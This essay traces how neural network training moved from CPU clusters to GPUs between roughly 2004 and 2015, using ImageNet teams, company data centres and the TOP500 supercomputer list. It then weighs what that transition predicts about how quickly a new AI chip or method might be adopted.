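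The network wasn't obviously too large for a card either. A connection is one use of a weight, and AlexNet has 724 million connections but only 61 million weights. Microsoft's network had fully connected layers of 3,000 outputs and a final layer of about 22,000, which suggests about 140 million weights if its last convolutional layer was shaped like AlexNet's. Those weights, their gradients and a running average of the changes would take up about 1.7 gigabytes. A K20 has 5 gigabytes of memory, so the network might well have fitted, though with a smaller batch than usual.

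Microsoft's choice of CPUs for Adam looks more like a matter of skills. Chilimbi and colleagues write that their earlier experience with large distributed systems guided the design, and they wanted to prove that this approach could work for neural networks. Microsoft's speech researchers had been training on GPUs since 2010, so the company as a whole was not locked in. The Adam team started from a single-machine program by Patrice Simard, who had helped write Microsoft's GPU programs of 2005 and 2006.

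In 2012 Google had a network too large for any single graphics card's memory. Two years later, GoogLeNet's designers estimated that a few GPUs could have trained it, so memory no longer explains the choice of CPUs. DistBelief explains at least part of it. *Google DistBelief paper*, a 2017 blog post, notes that the system did not support training across several GPUs, so researchers who wanted its convenience and its thousands of machines had to use CPUs. Of all the cases here, this comes closest to lock-in by existing code.

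### When companies bought GPUs

Google, Microsoft, Facebook and Baidu do not seem to have published how many GPUs they bought or when. Individual teams started using GPUs early, with Microsoft's speech group doing so by 2010 and Google's by 2011. Those teams needed a few cards rather than a new kind of data centre.

The clearest sign that companies were buying GPUs in volume is Facebook's Big Sur, a server that holds eight Nvidia Tesla M40 cards. Data Center Frontier's *Big Sur* reports that Facebook worked with Nvidia on the design and kept its heat and power use low enough for it to run beside ordinary CPU servers in its Oregon data centre. One machine probably drew around 3,000 watts under full load, according to The Next Platform. A company that wanted hundreds of GPUs therefore had to plan for power and cooling, which were not a concern for a student with a PC.

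Big Sur cannot be older than the second half of 2015. Its M40 GPUs belong to Nvidia's Maxwell generation, and The Next Platform's *Nvidia Ramps Up GPU Deep Learning Performance*, from the middle of that year, states that Nvidia sold no Maxwell card in its Tesla line. The same article describes Nvidia's computing business as still dominated by scientific simulation, which would probably not have been true if Google or Facebook had already been buying very large numbers of GPUs for neural networks.

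Ian Buck of Nvidia told Data Center Frontier that training a network took three months on CPUs, a month once Facebook added GPUs, and less than a day on the eight-card Big Sur. Going from three months to a day is a speedup of about 90x, or 11x per card, which is in line with what other users measured. But Buck did not name the network and may not have meant the same one throughout. Yahoo's photo site Flickr gave firmer numbers for a smaller system. Training its image-tagging network took 16 days on one Titan X card and five days on four.

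There is less evidence for Google, Baidu and Microsoft. A machine-written summary of a Wired article on NVIDIA's site lists Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu as companies adopting its GPUs, but gives no quantities. According to the summary, Jeff Dean, who led the DistBelief work, said that Google used GPUs both to train networks and to run them for users. By then Google had released TensorFlow, DistBelief's successor, which did support GPUs. The companies thus seem to have moved from CPU clusters to GPU servers mostly in 2014 and 2015, two or three years after AlexNet and a year or two after the contest teams.

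### Running the trained networks

A speech recognition network is trained once but runs every time someone talks to a phone, and CPUs were much more competitive at running networks than at training them. Requests needed quick answers, which left little time to collect large batches, and Google's 2011 study had found that GPUs lose most of their advantage without large batches. Data centres also already had CPU servers, with spare capacity at night.

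Google was worried about how much computing it would need. In an interview published by Google Cloud, Dean recalls estimating that if hundreds of millions of people talked to Google for three minutes a day, the company would have to double the number of computers in its data centres.

The timings from 2011 allow a rough check. The fastest CPU program needed 0.36 seconds to process a second of speech, probably on one core. Three hundred million people talking for three minutes each produce 54 billion seconds of speech, which would keep about 225,000 cores busy all day, or 14,000 machines with 16 cores each. Google certainly had far more machines than that, so Dean must have been thinking of larger networks or peak hours. If the 2011 GPU processed many people's speech together in batches of 128 frames, it would have needed 0.02 seconds per second of speech, so Google would have needed about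 12,500 cards. That is a small saving in machines, and Google would have had to buy the cards.

Google later developed its own chip, the TPU, built around matrix multiplication. So at least one large user moved partly to GPUs and partly to another chip to run trained networks, and the 90% threshold for GPUs may never have applied there. It is hard to say how much of this work stayed on CPUs after 2014. Chip sales figures would not show it, because every GPU server also contains CPUs, and a CPU server can run both neural networks and databases.

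### Did CPUs hold neural networks back for decades?

Lock-in can explain delay only from about 2007, when CUDA made GPUs usable for people outside graphics. Sara Hooker, a researcher at Google, makes a much larger claim about the years before that. In *The Hardware Lottery*, she argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than its rivals. Her main example of an idea that lost out this way is neural networks.

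Hooker argues that the essential algorithms were ready by 1989, when researchers first trained convolutional networks with backpropagation, but that the field accepted deep networks only about three decades later. In her account, the usual machine in between was the CPU, which handles large matrix products badly because it fetches data from memory through a single narrow channel. Better hardware did not appear, because CPUs were improving so quickly that a specialized chip would soon be out of date, and because the parallel machines that companies did build were mostly meant for programs that reason with logical rules. The popular languages of the day, LISP and Prolog, also favoured such programs. Researchers later discovered by luck that GPUs could train networks. Hooker also takes a general principle from the first sentence of *Anna Karenina*, that a breakthrough needs many conditions at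 once and fails if any one of them is missing.

The claim that the algorithms were ready is mostly right. Chilimbi and colleagues, who had no stake in GPUs, also write that the core methods had hardly changed since the 1980s and 1990s and that computing power was the main reason for the recent successes. But some changes mattered, such as AlexNet's max(0, *x*) function, which would have shortened training in 1995 too.

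Hooker overstates how badly CPUs suited the task when she writes that it "simply wasn't possible" to train networks with several layers on them. Intel's engineers came close to a CPU's theoretical peak in matrix multiplication, because well-tuned code seldom uses the narrow channel between processor and memory. CPUs were limited by how much arithmetic they could do, so Google and Microsoft trained deep networks on them by using more of them.

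Her own figures also limit how much delay the CPU could have caused. She says microprocessor performance grew about a thousandfold between 1980 and 2010, which is ten doublings, or one every three years. A GPU that is ten times faster than a CPU is therefore about ten years ahead of it. Fair speedups range from 3x to 20x, which gives a lead of five to thirteen years. So if someone had sold a chip with the GPU's advantage all along, any given network would have become practical to train roughly one decade sooner, not three decades. This estimate assumes that such a chip was possible in 1990. It also leaves out the people and data that earlier successes would have attracted, which could have sped up progress further.

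Parallel machines did exist, as Hooker says, and not all of them were used for logic programs. A Carnegie Mellon group trained neural networks on one, IBM's GF11, but this did not start a revolution. Hooker would answer, fairly, that such machines were rare and had no common software. If so, neural networks lacked a cheap and popular parallel machine, which is a narrower complaint than a lack of suitable hardware.

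Whether the arrival of the GPU was luck depends on the period. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) objects that researchers can influence hardware design as well as follow it, and recommends writing algorithms for machines that do not exist yet, partly to create a market for them. Researchers did have such influence after 2012, when Yann LeCun and others were talking to Nvidia's engineers before cuDNN came out. It would have been much harder in the 1990s. According to Hooker, a new chip costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop, and neural network researchers then had no customers to offer, so "luck" seems a reasonable word for those years.

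She illustrates the GPU's effect with Google's cat network, writing that others matched it a year later with two CPU cores and four GPUs. The smaller system, built at Stanford, had 24 CPU cores and 12 GPUs. She may have mistaken the description of one server, which had two quad-core CPUs, for that of the whole system. Her example is only slightly weaker with the correct figures, since three machines still did the work of a thousand.

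The *Anna Karenina* principle weakens her case more. If success needs every condition at once, then hardware was one of several missing conditions, and labelled data was another. ImageNet did not exist before 2009. A researcher with a GPU in 1995 could have trained networks faster, but would still have been limited to small datasets, such as sets of digits.

Other papers extend the idea of a lottery. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) argues that it can help a field as well as harm it, because suitable hardware can speed up progress by drawing people to what works now. Its example is AlexNet on GPUs. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) adds that the choice of tests also helps decide which methods look best. The events of 2011 and 2012 fit that second idea well. The GTX 580 cards that trained AlexNet came from the same generation as the GTX 480 that Cireşan's group was using by January 2011. The hardware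 had barely changed between that group's contest wins, which most vision researchers ignored, and AlexNet's, but the test images had changed to pictures of things like dogs, mushrooms and container ships.

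## What the case can predict about other hardware

Anyone who expects a new kind of chip to speed up AI has to guess how long people would take to switch to it. The move to GPUs is a natural calibration point, meaning a past case whose measured speed helps to estimate the speed of a future one. An argument from it could run like this:

1. From a known date, GPUs trained neural networks faster than CPUs by a known factor.
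2. Nearly everyone who trained neural networks had moved to GPUs by 2014.
3. They moved even though lock-in stood in the way.
4. A future change of hardware would resemble this one.
5. Better hardware can therefore spread in a few years.

Deep learning's move from CPUs to GPUs shows that a field can change hardware quickly, since a single example is enough to prove that something is possible, without any assumptions about the future. An estimate of how many years another move will probably take is only as reliable as the resemblance between the two cases.

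### How much better the GPU was

The claim about the speedup is roughly right. 2009, the year of the Stanford timings, is a fair starting date, and a researcher who switched then from an ordinary program with a good CPU library could expect training to run 10 to 20 times faster. Hardly anyone knew this factor at the time. Published speedups ranged from about 3x to more than 150x, depending on the CPU program used for comparison, and high figures still circulated after AlexNet. According to Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *How GPUs Help Computers Understand What They’re Seeing*, Rob Fergus of New York University told more than 200 people at an Nvidia conference that GPUs gave a 50x speedup over CPUs alone.

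The true speedup can't by itself explain when people switched to GPUs. Some may have bought a card because they believed GPUs were 50 times faster, and others may have waited because Intel's engineers had made them doubt every reported speedup. The figure probably mattered less after October 2012, since the AlexNet paper gave no CPU timing and other teams copied the network anyway.

Price also mattered, and a fast GPU cost only a few hundred dollars. A chip ten times faster than today's GPUs but ten times as expensive would do the same amount of training per dollar, so only people short of time or electricity would have reason to buy it.

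GPUs also benefited from slowing progress in CPUs. insideHPC's *TOP500 Shows Growing Momentum for Accelerators* (2015) remarks that the industry could no longer rely on performance doubling every 18 months. At that pace, CPUs would have made up a tenfold lead in five years, leaving little time to earn back the cost of new software. If doubling takes four years, the same lead lasts 13 years. A new chip would have to stay ahead of GPUs rather than CPUs, and manufacturers now design GPUs with neural networks in mind.

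### Nearly everyone, in a growing field

In the ImageNet contest, apparently 20 of 24 teams used GPUs in 2013, and between 91% and 95% did in 2014. Most of these teams were new, rather than teams that had switched from CPUs.

Growth in the number of teams would have produced most of the rise in the GPU share even if no team had switched from CPUs. Suppose that all six CPU teams of 2012 had returned unchanged in both later years, and that every other team had used GPUs. The GPU share would have been 18 of 24 teams (75%) in 2013 and 29 of about 35 (83%) in 2014.

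The same reasoning works for any growing field. If the old users never switch, all newcomers choose the new hardware, and the total grows by a factor *g* each year, then the old users' share shrinks by that factor each year. To fall from 90% to 10% it has to shrink ninefold, so the 10–90 time is

*t* = ln 9 / ln *g*

| What is growing | Growth per year | 10–90 time if nobody switches |
|---|---|---|
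| ImageNet teams, 2012 to 2014 | 2.2x | 2.7 years |
| Computer vision papers on arXiv, 2012 to 2014 | 1.5x | 5.2 years |
| Computing power of AI chips sold, 2026 | 2.5x | 2.4 years |
| A field that grows by 10% a year | 1.1x | 23 years |

The counts of vision papers come from Ben-Nun and Hoefler's survey. The figure for AI chips is an estimate by Epoch AI, a research company that tracks trends in AI, reported in ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026).

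The third row best supports the idea that new hardware could spread quickly today. When sales grow 2.5 times a year for several years, the stock of installed chips grows at nearly the same rate. If every chip sold after some date were of a new kind, that kind could go from 10% to 90% of the world's AI computing power in under two and a half years, even if nobody threw out a GPU. But someone would have to manufacture the new chip in those quantities from the start, and buyers would have to trust it enough to spend their whole budget on it.

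Even the contest teams that changed hardware gave up very little. According to The Next Platform, most of them shifted to "hybrid CPU-GPU machines", so a team that found the GPU disappointing could go on using the CPU.

### Between one year and eleven

The "few years" in the argument depends on the choice of start and end dates. The table gives the interval in whole calendar years for four possible starts and three possible ends, so an entry can be off by several months.

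| Start | Most ImageNet teams (2013) | About 95% of ImageNet teams (2014) | Company data centres (about 2015) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004, first large GPU timing | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| 2006, convolutional networks on a GPU | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 2009, Stanford timings | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 2012, AlexNet | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The last column has the weakest evidence. Ben-Nun and Hoefler write that from 2015, clusters of machines with accelerators (chips such as GPUs that work beside the CPU to speed up heavy arithmetic) became the default for machine learning at all scales. They counted the hardware in research papers, not what companies bought. But the date fits Facebook's eight-GPU server, which can't be older than the second half of 2015.

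The years 2009 to 2014 are the relevant comparison for a new chip whose advantage has just been carefully measured. They began with good evidence of a large training speedup and ended with nearly all the contest teams using GPUs. For three of those years, most vision researchers had no interest in neural networks, so a field that already cared about the task might move sooner. Speech recognition groups took about two years after Microsoft's 2010 result.

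The rapid shift from 2012 to 2014 shows how quickly people follow once a contest they care about has a decisive winner, but it doesn't help predict when that win will come. In 2009, a forecaster who knew that adoption would take two years after the decisive result would still not have known whether that result would come in 2010 or 2020.

For owners of large installed systems, the end point should be when GPUs reached company data centres, six years after the Stanford timings and three years after AlexNet. Most AI computing power is now in company data centres, so these intervals are more relevant to a present-day forecast than those for the contest.

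The rows for 2004 and 2006 are the ones to compare with a chip that exists only as a laboratory prototype. They shouldn't count as delay in adoption, because GPUs then trained models at most slightly faster than a well-programmed CPU and were awkward to program. Much of the time went into making the GPU worth adopting. A prototype would need the same work, so nine to eleven years seems a better guess for it than two.

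### The weight of lock-in

The argument holds only if lock-in to CPUs was strong. If people had little to overcome in moving to GPUs, a forecaster can't use their speed to predict how fast people will switch hardware when they have a lot to overcome.

In this case, groups with less lock-in switched faster. Newcomers to the contest had no old code and started on GPUs, while Google and Microsoft, which had CPU clusters, bought GPU servers in quantity a year or two after the contest teams had finished moving. This is consistent with lock-in slowing people down, but there are only two or three observations, and the companies may have waited for other reasons.

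A chip meant to replace the GPU would compete with more than ten years of tuned GPU routines, of which cuDNN was an early part. In 2012, the equivalent for CPU users was a BLAS library, and Nvidia already had a substitute for it. However, frameworks have moved the work of switching from thousands of users to the chip's maker and a few framework developers. They could do it once for everyone, but they would have to do it well before anyone switched.

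### Supercomputers took much longer

Scientists who run supercomputers could adopt the same GPUs in the same years. The TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, records how many use accelerators. The count was 19 in June 2011 (TOP500, *Highlights*, 2011), 57 a year later (TOP500, *Highlights*, 2012), and 54 in 2013, down from 62 six months before (TOP500, *Highlights*, 2013). It had reached 145 by late 2019 (TOP500, 2019) and 276 by June 2026 (TOP500, *Highlights*, 2026). The latest count is 291, in November 2026 (Tom's Hardware, *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, 2026).

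| List | Systems with accelerators | Share | Fitted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2011 | 19 | 4% | 10% |
| June 2012 | 57 | 11% | 11% |
| November 2012 | 62 | 12% | 12% |
| June 2013 | 54 | 11% | 13% |
| November 2015 | More than 100 | Over 20% | 18% |
| November 2019 | 145 | 29% | 30% |
| November 2025 | 255 | 51% | 54% |
| June 2026 | 276 | 55% | 57% |
| November 2026 | 291 | 58% | 58% |

The list passed 10% by June 2012 and is still far from 90% more than 14 years later. The last column shows a logistic curve, the S-shape also used for the contest teams, drawn through the shares of June 2012 and November 2026. It comes within about three percentage points of every count in between. Its slope is 0.165 a year, compared with 2.34 for the contest. The 10–90 time is therefore 4.39 / 0.165, or about 27 years, while the contest teams took roughly two years with the same kind of chip. On this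 curve, supercomputers would reach 90% around 2038.

The first row shows how far off a forecast from early data can be. The number of accelerated systems tripled between June 2011 and June 2012. A logistic curve through those two points has a 10–90 time of 3.7 years and reaches 90% at the start of 2016. But in November 2015 the list had just over a hundred such systems, about a fifth of the total, according to insideHPC. The estimate for the contest teams also rests on a steep early rise, and nobody can check how that rise would have continued among groups outside the contest.

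The TOP500's fixed size may partly explain the difference. The list always has 500 places, so the share changes only when new systems replace old ones. Tom's Hardware reports 27 new systems in November 2026, the fewest since the project began in 1993. The list comes out twice a year, so at that rate it would take about nine years to replace every system.

Supercomputers also run many kinds of programs for scientists in different fields. An old NVIDIA sales presentation lists 287 applications that GPUs could speed up, and programmers had to adapt each one. Neural networks needed little besides fast matrix multiplication, so everyone working on them could use the same few routines.

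Accelerators' share of the list is lower when measured by number of machines than by computing power. In November 2015 they supplied a third of the list's total speed, although only about a fifth of the systems had them. In June 2026 eight accelerated machines in the top ten accounted for 39% of the total. The owners of the largest machines had evidently moved first. The 10–90 time for computing power would therefore be shorter than 27 years, but still much longer than two.

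LineShine, at the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen, has led the list of fastest supercomputers since June 2026 with only 304-core CPUs and no accelerators. It beats El Capitan, an American machine with AMD accelerators, by about a fifth in the usual test with 64-bit numbers. In a test that allows numbers with fewer bits, El Capitan runs at 16.7 billion billion operations a second and LineShine at 7.9. Neural networks tolerate the shorter numbers in most of their arithmetic, but much scientific work does not. A chip can therefore be clearly better for one group of users and offer nothing to another, so a 10–90 time measured among neural network researchers won't transfer to a mixed population.

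In November 2019, none of the 145 accelerated systems on the TOP500 list used Nvidia's Ampere or Hopper chips, which were not out yet, or AMD's Instinct chips. By June 2026, 62 of the list's 276 accelerated systems used Ampere, 107 used Hopper and 32 used Instinct. Nvidia's customers could move to Ampere or Hopper and keep running the same CUDA programs, but after six and a half years those two generations were in only 61% of the accelerated systems, partly because supercomputers stay in service for years. Switching from Nvidia to AMD was harder, and Instinct chips were in 12% of the systems.

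### A case chosen for its success

People remember the GPU because it succeeded, but lists of accelerators from those years include others with good prospects. A forecaster in 2011 would have had trouble predicting which would succeed.

Five of the 19 accelerated supercomputers on the June 2011 TOP500 list used the Cell, the PlayStation 3 processor developed by Sony, Toshiba and IBM. Like the GPU, it did a lot of arithmetic in parallel, and gamers had paid for its production. A year later only two supercomputers on the list used it. Intel's Xeon Phi, a card with many simple CPU cores, seemed even more likely to succeed. Intel already made most supercomputer processors, and in June 2013 the Xeon Phi was in 11 systems, including Tianhe-2, which had just become the fastest in the world. But Nvidia's GPUs were in 23 of the 24 new accelerated systems in November 2015, according to insideHPC, and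 Intel later gave up the Xeon Phi. Aurora, the largest machine with Intel accelerators on the June 2026 list, uses GPUs.

The neural network chips of the 1990s, which never displaced the CPU, belong in the same group.

The five years from the Stanford timings to near-universal use is how long a successful chip took, so a forecast for a new chip also has to include the chance that it succeeds at all. If one in three promising accelerators catches on, a new one with a fast benchmark has at most a one-in-three chance of taking over within five years, even if every success is as quick as the GPU's. The one in three is only an illustration, since the Cell, the Xeon Phi and the GPU are too few to estimate a rate. A proper estimate would start with a list of chips that had a tenfold advantage in some measured task, chosen without looking at what happened to them. It would include those that are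 still spreading slowly, such as GPUs in supercomputers, whose time would be listed as "more than 14 years".

### How many cards the whole contest needed

The field that moved to GPUs in two years was also small. AlexNet trained on two cards in 2012. For the 2015 ImageNet contest, NVIDIA and IBM offered qualifying teams free use of a server with four GPUs, which suggests that a serious team was expected to need about that many by then. At least 35 teams took part in 2014, so at two to four cards each, they would have used 70 to 140 cards in total. Some teams surely had more and some had one, but even 16 cards per team would make only 560.

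Milakov gives 235 watts as the peak power of a Tesla K40 alone. NVIDIA's sales presentation gives 4 kilowatts for the three Stanford servers that repeated Google's cat experiment with 12 GPUs, or 333 watts per GPU including the rest of the server. The table uses 333 watts as its estimate.

| Cards per team | Cards for 35 teams | Power with servers | Capacity of the largest AI data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
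| 2 | 70 | 23 kilowatts | 44,000 times as much |
| 4 | 140 | 47 kilowatts | 22,000 times as much |
| 16 | 560 | 187 kilowatts | 5,600 times as much |

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the largest site, which Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, at about 1,037 megawatts in November 2026. Colossus 2, the second largest, has about 946 megawatts, some 20,000 times the power of the four-card estimate. Like that estimate, these figures cover the computing equipment and leave out cooling. They are capacities, and a site does not always run at full power. Epoch AI infers many of them from satellite pictures and permits, and says its estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. An error of that size hardly affects the comparison. The entire contest could have run on the power supply of a few dozen houses, whereas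 one site can now draw more than San Diego's average use of about 800 megawatts.

The hardware was also inexpensive. The same presentation prices the Stanford servers at $33,000, or $2,750 per GPU, and The Register's figure of $20,000 comes to about $1,700 per GPU. At those prices, 140 cards with their servers would have cost between $230,000 and $390,000. Nvidia was already making huge numbers of cards for gamers, so it could fill a researcher's order without building a factory or taking cards away from other buyers.

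The maker of a new kind of chip would first need space in a chip factory, memory, and buildings with enough power and cooling. ITPro reports that the AI boom has made memory and other components increasingly hard to get, and that the TOP500's organisers blame this, not any slowdown in technology, for the lack of new supercomputers. Huawei, which designs its own Ascend chips, is trying to build at scale on something other than Nvidia's hardware. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* (2026) estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. The gap probably has more to do with how many good chips Huawei can get made than with reluctance to use them.

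Large deployments can be fast. Epoch AI's timeline for the Colossus 2 data center shows no capacity in February 2025, the equivalent of 280,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips that October, and twice that by April 2026. The capacity of the largest single site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024. Companies install chips very quickly when they want them and can get them. But these chips already had factories, software and buyers.

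### Whether a future case would be alike

The buyers have changed as much as the scale. In 2013 a few dozen teams and some thousands of researchers each chose their own hardware, and could often switch for the price of a graphics card. By the end of 2025, according to the TOP500's organisers, five large American companies owned an estimated 71% of the world's AI computing power. That averages 14% each, so one company switching could take a new chip past the 10% mark. These companies are much more like Google in 2012, which had its own training system and thousands of servers it had already paid for, than like a student with a PC. Even if all five switched completely, the new chip's share would be 71%, well short of near-universal.

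Chip designers now make chips specifically for neural networks. Prytkova and Vannuccini (2020) argue that AI used to matter little to the semiconductor industry, and that its sudden growth has been an external shock that led to many new chips with different designs. The GPUs of 2009 were designed for games and happened to be good at matrix multiplication. Designers of a new AI chip can start from the calculations that networks need, so the chip should suit them better and have a bigger advantage. But its maker has to recover the whole cost from AI users, and it competes with the GPU and all the other new chips. Buyers may prefer to wait when they have several chips to choose from.

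The case is therefore a fairly weak match for a new kind of chip, and a closer one for a new method that runs on chips already in use. The cards that trained AlexNet were on sale to gamers before the network existed, and CUDA was five years old. The rapid change after October 2012 was the spread of a way to use them. If someone found a much better way to build AI systems tomorrow and it ran well on GPUs, the hardware would already be in place, in far larger quantities than in 2012, and other groups could copy the method about as fast as they could read the paper and get time on the machines. If it ran badly on GPUs, the supercomputers' move to GPUs, still unfinished after 14 years, would be as relevant as the contest's, which took two.
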